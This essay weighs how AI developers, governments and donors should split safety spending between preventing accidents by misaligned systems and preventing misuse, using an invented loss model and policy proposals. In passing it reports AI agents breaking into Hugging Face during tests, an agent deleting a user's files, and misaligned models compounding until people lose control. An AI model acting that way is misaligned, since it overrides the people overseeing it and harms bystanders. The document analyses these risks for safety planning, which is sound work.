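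The estimate's main weakness is that dependence on effectiveness, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars reduces extinction risk. A simple check also suggests that 15.8 percent is too high. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person. On Jones's assumptions, it would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.033 percentage points, which is worth about $3,300 per person at $10 million per life. The discrepancy seems to arise because the March 2025 version of the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the cost of ten years of spending as if it were one year's.

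Jones's case for large spending is stronger if the risk is higher. At 5 percent, the lower of the two median estimates he cites from a survey of AI researchers, the same spending would be worth about $17,000 per person, or twice its cost. Counting the welfare of future generations would also raise its value. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones has two worst cases in mind, an engineered virus in the wrong hands and a superintelligent AI that wipes people out, perhaps without malice. But his model treats them as a single risk, so it doesn't help divide the spending between preventing misuse and preventing accidents.

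Extra safety work also has to take computing power from something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research, which makes models more powerful. Only taking it from capability research delays new models, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better models. With the paper's other main assumptions unchanged, capability research is the better source when it uses more than 64 percent of a company's computing power. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. This suggests that the computing power should come from capability research, although the 73 percent includes serving free users and some safety work.

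### What the last dollar should prevent

A common way to divide a budget is in proportion to expected harm, the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites this advice from ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. This is a reasonable starting point when nobody knows what the remedies cost, but a large risk should not get most of the money if spending can't reduce it.

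A better rule is that the last dollar spent on preventing accidents should prevent as much expected harm as the last dollar spent on preventing misuse. If the last dollar for accidents prevents $3 of harm and the last dollar for misuse prevents $5, moving a dollar from accidents to misuse prevents about $2 more harm. The company should keep moving money until the two amounts are equal, or until one side has no money left to move.

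Here is an invented example. Suppose accidents and misuse would each cause a loss of 100 if a company did nothing. After it spends a on accidents and m on misuse, the remaining losses are

accident loss = 100·exp(−a) and misuse loss = 100·exp(−2m).

The 2 in the exponent makes misuse protection more effective. One unit of spending removes 63 percent of the accident loss or 86 percent of the misuse loss. Additional spending prevents accident losses at a rate of 100·exp(−a) and misuse losses at a rate of 200·exp(−2m). The best split makes these rates equal, which happens when 2m − a = 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Since a and m add up to the budget, the best amount for misuse is a third of the budget plus 0.23.

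| Budget | Spent on misuse | Spent on accidents | Remaining misuse loss | Remaining accident loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 55 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 45 | 90 |
| 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 25 | 50 |
| 3.00 | 1.23 | 1.77 | 8.5 | 17 |

The first 0.35 goes entirely to preventing misuse, because that takes less effort. But each unit spent leaves less misuse to prevent, so preventing accidents receives two thirds of the rest. Real safeguards can have the same diminishing returns. If a filter stops 95 of 100 dangerous requests, a second one can stop at most five more.

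Finding the best split matters less than avoiding neglect of either side. With a budget of 3, the best split leaves a total loss of 26, and an equal split leaves 27. Spending everything on preventing misuse leaves 100, and spending everything on preventing accidents leaves 105. Nobody knows the true formulas, but a company that funds both kinds of work substantially may do nearly as well as one that could calculate the best split.

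In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) explains why the true formulas are so hard to find. To estimate the danger from AI-assisted weapons, for example, researchers would need to know how much a model helps each type of attacker with each type of weapon. Good answers may come only after dangerous systems exist. Karnofsky therefore recommends that companies adopt provisional safeguards early and keep revising them. Companies could divide a safety budget the same way, starting with a rough split between accidents and misuse and moving money when tests reveal a weakness on either side.

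### When a company bears only part of the harm

The splits in the table minimize the total loss to everyone affected, but a company may bear only part of that loss. Suppose it bears half of the accident losses, because customers leave after a failure, but only a tenth of the misuse losses, which fall mostly on strangers. With a budget of 3, it minimizes its own losses by spending 2.31 on accidents and 0.69 on misuse, which raises the total loss from 26 to 35. With a budget of 0.5, it would spend nothing on misuse.

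If the company bore a tenth of both losses, it would divide its budget correctly but spend too little. If each unit of spending costs as much as a unit of loss, the best total for society would be 7.3, but the company would stop at 3.8. Making companies pay for more of the harm they cause can therefore improve both how much they spend on safety and how they divide it.

The bias can also favor preventing misuse. A company that fears headlines about a terrorist using its chatbot more than it fears its test agents damaging another firm would spend too much on filters and too little on containment. The bias depends on who bears each kind of loss, which varies even among accidents, since those affected included a customer, PocketOS, and a bystander, Hugging Face.

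### The case for putting accidents first

Most misuse protection screens customers and their requests, so it does little when a system causes harm that nobody asked for. Developers also use new models themselves before selling them. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. A misaligned model could therefore affect the design of later models before any customer has used it. The Decoder reports Anthropic's warning that occasional misalignment could build up over time, becoming more common and harder to understand, until people lose control.

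Protection against misuse may eventually depend on preventing accidents. Bengio and colleagues expect that AI systems will be able to get around defences that people design. Defenders would then need powerful AI of their own, which they could rely on only if researchers had already learned to make it safe and aligned. On this view, a developer that postpones alignment research also delays its best future defence against criminals.

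Another reason to start with accidents is that knowledge gained early protects every later model, whereas a classifier works only while someone keeps running and updating it. In Gan's model, where the danger is misaligned AI, spending a constant 14.8 percent of computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Starting at 25.8 percent and later returning to 5 percent lowers it to 52.1 percent, at the same cost to customers. These percentages come from an assumed scenario, but the advantage of learning early doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

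Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI both stress unsolved problems in alignment, which fits this position. But in the statements reported earlier, they were discussing the danger, not how to divide a budget.

One reply is that misuse filters can sometimes stop a system that acts wrongly by itself. METR thought OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions in the Hugging Face attack. Another is that a greater danger doesn't automatically deserve more money, because if nobody knows how to solve a problem, the next dollar may do more good elsewhere. Success in preventing accidents could also make misuse easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model that reliably does what its users want will be more useful to criminals.

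These replies apply more to alignment research than to containment and monitoring. A developer already knows how to close an open internet connection or stop an agent that is moving through its network. It doesn't have to settle the debate about superintelligence to see that it should have such measures in place before running the next model.

### The case for putting misuse first

Developers already know that some people want to misuse their models. Spies have used Claude to break into companies, and fraudsters use cloned voices. Predicting the severe harm that some people fear from misaligned systems requires further assumptions about those systems' goals and abilities.

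The number of people who could do great harm may also grow quickly. In slides from August 2025, Jones argued that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are rare. A cheap model that could design a lethal virus would put comparable power within reach of far more people. The concern is greatest for models that anyone can download. The Transformer article *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* warns that Chinese companies risk giving dangerous capabilities to non-state groups because they tend to publish their models' weights.

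Companies also have a commercial reason to prevent accidents, such as an agent deleting its user's files, because customers pay for reliable products. But a customer gains almost nothing when the same model refuses to help a stranger make poison. If customers already pay for some accident prevention, the safety budget should go to protections they won't pay for, such as preventing misuse.

In June 2026 the American government told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6 because of concerns that the model could be misused for cyberattacks. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. This was an emergency measure without defined standards, so it shows what worried officials at the time more than how they would divide a budget.

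Customers reward only the safety they can see, though, so they may pay for reliability but not for the containment that Hugging Face needed. Controls on release also come too late to prevent an accident during internal testing.

Another reply is that criminals can switch to a model with weaker safeguards, so a developer's filters may protect the public only until open-weight models catch up. If filters are as cheap as Anthropic's figures suggest, a company can soon afford good ones. After that, it needs a reason to keep spending most of each additional dollar on preventing misuse. One reason could be that some attacks are hard for filters to detect, especially in cybersecurity.

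Misuse protection is also easier to measure, because a developer can pay people to attack a filter and count how often they succeed. The results help a manager defend the budget, but they aren't evidence that misuse causes more harm than accidents do. A company that funds only what it can measure may neglect a dangerous failure that nobody has learned to test for.

### The case for changing incentives first

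Krueger objected to the label "accident" partly because it suggests that developers only need to be more careful. In a reply to critics, Krueger pointed out that structural incentives will keep pushing developers towards less caution. If a careful company loses its customers to a careless one, even a perfect division of the careful company's safety budget may do little to protect the public.

Getting a careless developer to spend a little on safety can reduce harm much more than improving how a careful one splits its budget. In the invented example, suppose two developers have equal influence on the total harm. One spends 3 on safety, split in the best way, and the other spends nothing, so the average loss is (26 + 200)/2 = 113. If the careful developer split its money equally instead, the average would rise by less than 1. If the careless developer spent just 0.5, split in the best way,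 the average would fall by 32.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring every leading American AI company to use a minimum share of its computing power, perhaps 25 percent, for safety research. Regulators would start the minimum at around 5 percent, low enough that little would go wrong if companies used all of it to improve capabilities instead.

One objection is that companies would relabel capability research as safety research, and much real research mixes the two. AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used the computing power set aside for safety to improve its models would then pay for all of the work but share the benefits with its competitors. Companies could also meet the safety requirement by donating computing power to safety nonprofits.

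Publication also has disadvantages. Companies might keep their most advanced code out of the experiments, which would make the findings less relevant to their real systems. Publishing every successful attack on a classifier would also help criminals. The proposal allows exceptions to publication, which outside auditors would approve. But a minimum for total safety spending wouldn't stop a company from spending it all on preventing accidents, or all on preventing misuse, if that suited it.

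Competition between countries may require an international agreement. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes another AI Futures Project proposal, Plan A, as an arms control deal between the United States and China. Both countries would regulate their most advanced AI so that neither had to worry about the other cutting corners. Semafor reports that critics who favour faster development reject the premise that superintelligent AI would inevitably destroy humanity, but a smaller chance of disaster might also justify such a deal.

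Fist, Khan and colleagues make a more practical criticism in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They aren't sure that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the drawbacks, partly because governments might regulate badly. They want policies that don't put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or concentrate power in a few firms. AI Futures Project acknowledges that a fixed limit on computing power for capability research gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, when a delay is worth least.

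Changing incentives can't replace a decision about the budget either. New rules can take years, and companies are already running agents. Whoever writes the rules also has to choose between preventing accidents and preventing misuse. But a developer can make its own systems safer and help change incentives by paying for safeguards that outsiders can verify, since these give regulators a working example that they can require of everyone.

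### Measures that serve both purposes

Securing a model's weights helps against both thieves and misaligned systems. Bengio and colleagues want governments to require that exceptionally capable systems have security that could withstand hackers working for a state. Separate budgets for accidents and misuse can make such measures look less valuable than they are.

Suppose the company in the example has spent its first 0.5 and has another 0.1 available. Spending the 0.1 on better security would reduce each remaining loss by 8 percent, preventing 7.2 of accident loss and 3.6 of misuse loss. The accident team could prevent 8.6 by spending it on its own work, and the misuse team could prevent 8.2. Each team would therefore reject the security upgrade if it counted only its own benefit, even though the upgrade prevents 10.8 in total, more than either alternative. A company should fund shared measures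 centrally before it divides the rest of the budget.

Evaluations also help prevent both accidents and misuse. Bengio and colleagues point out that current tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, so developers need large safety margins. Better tests would be less likely to miss a dangerous ability, which would allow smaller margins. They would also help a developer decide which requests to block and how tightly to contain its own agents.

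Preventing accidents and preventing misuse can share only part of the monitoring budget. The company can use the same secure records, alarm system and on-call staff to watch its customers and its own agents. But it needs to fund separate detectors for each, as well as separate staff who understand what each alarm means.

### Where the two aims conflict

Restricting access to a model makes misuse harder, but it also means fewer outsiders can find the faults that cause accidents. Bengio and colleagues want outside auditors to work on site from the start of a model's development, with permission to inspect its internal workings and retrain it. Anyone with such access might leak or steal the model. A company can reduce that risk by vetting auditors and keeping the weights on its own computers, but auditors who need the company's permission may hesitate to criticise it.

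Developers also hire many of the people best able to examine them. Hashim notes that Jones and two other economists recently left universities for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical professor of economics, philosophy or political science. Insiders can see evidence that nobody else can, but they are less free to publish it.

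Misuse tests can also cause accidents, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so the budget for a test should include the cost of containing it. Otherwise the company may believe it can afford more misuse tests than it can run safely.

### How the answer changes with the spender

A closed developer, which keeps its models on its own computers, can control both how it uses a model and who else may use it. For such a developer, much of the dispute over whether to prevent accidents or misuse first is about timing. It needs containment and monitoring before its own agents start work, and customer filters before it releases the model. After funding the measures that help with both problems, it makes sense to buy the cheap, effective filters and spend most of the remaining money on preventing accidents. Evidence that attackers are getting past the filters would be a reason to change that balance.

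An open-weight developer can't make users keep its filters after release. Suppose this makes its spending against misuse a tenth as effective, so that the remaining misuse loss in the example becomes 100·exp(−0.2m). Even the best division of a budget of 3 would leave a misuse loss of 79 and an accident loss of 16, so no split solves the problem. The developer has to test for dangerous abilities before publication, leave dangerous material out of the training data, and be willing to keep a model private. Because it can't monitor or withdraw every copy, it also has to address any alignment problems before release.

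Governments should consider harm to everyone, including people who never buy an AI product. They can fund protection that works whichever company's model causes the harm, such as faster vaccine development and repairs to essential software. The Institute for Progress proposes that once automated AI research crosses a threshold of severe risk, policy should encourage companies to move resources from that research into making models safer, making society more resilient or widening the use of existing AI. Governments can also make developers liable for foreseeable harm. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research, which would make the companies that use the most computing power pay the most.

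A donor usually has much less money and can't order a company to do anything. Its best choice depends on what companies and governments have left undone. In the earlier example, the company that bore more of the accident losses spent 2.31 on preventing accidents and 0.69 on preventing misuse. A donor's next dollar would then prevent five times as much harm if spent on preventing misuse, even though the best split would have put more into preventing accidents than misuse. If the company had neglected containment instead, the donor should fund containment work.

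Donors also have to consider what they can influence. They can't install a classifier in a company's product, but they can pay independent researchers to test it, develop defences against biological weapons, or study alignment problems with no immediate commercial value. Independence may be worth paying for, because a researcher who doesn't depend on an AI company for a salary can publish results the company would rather keep private.
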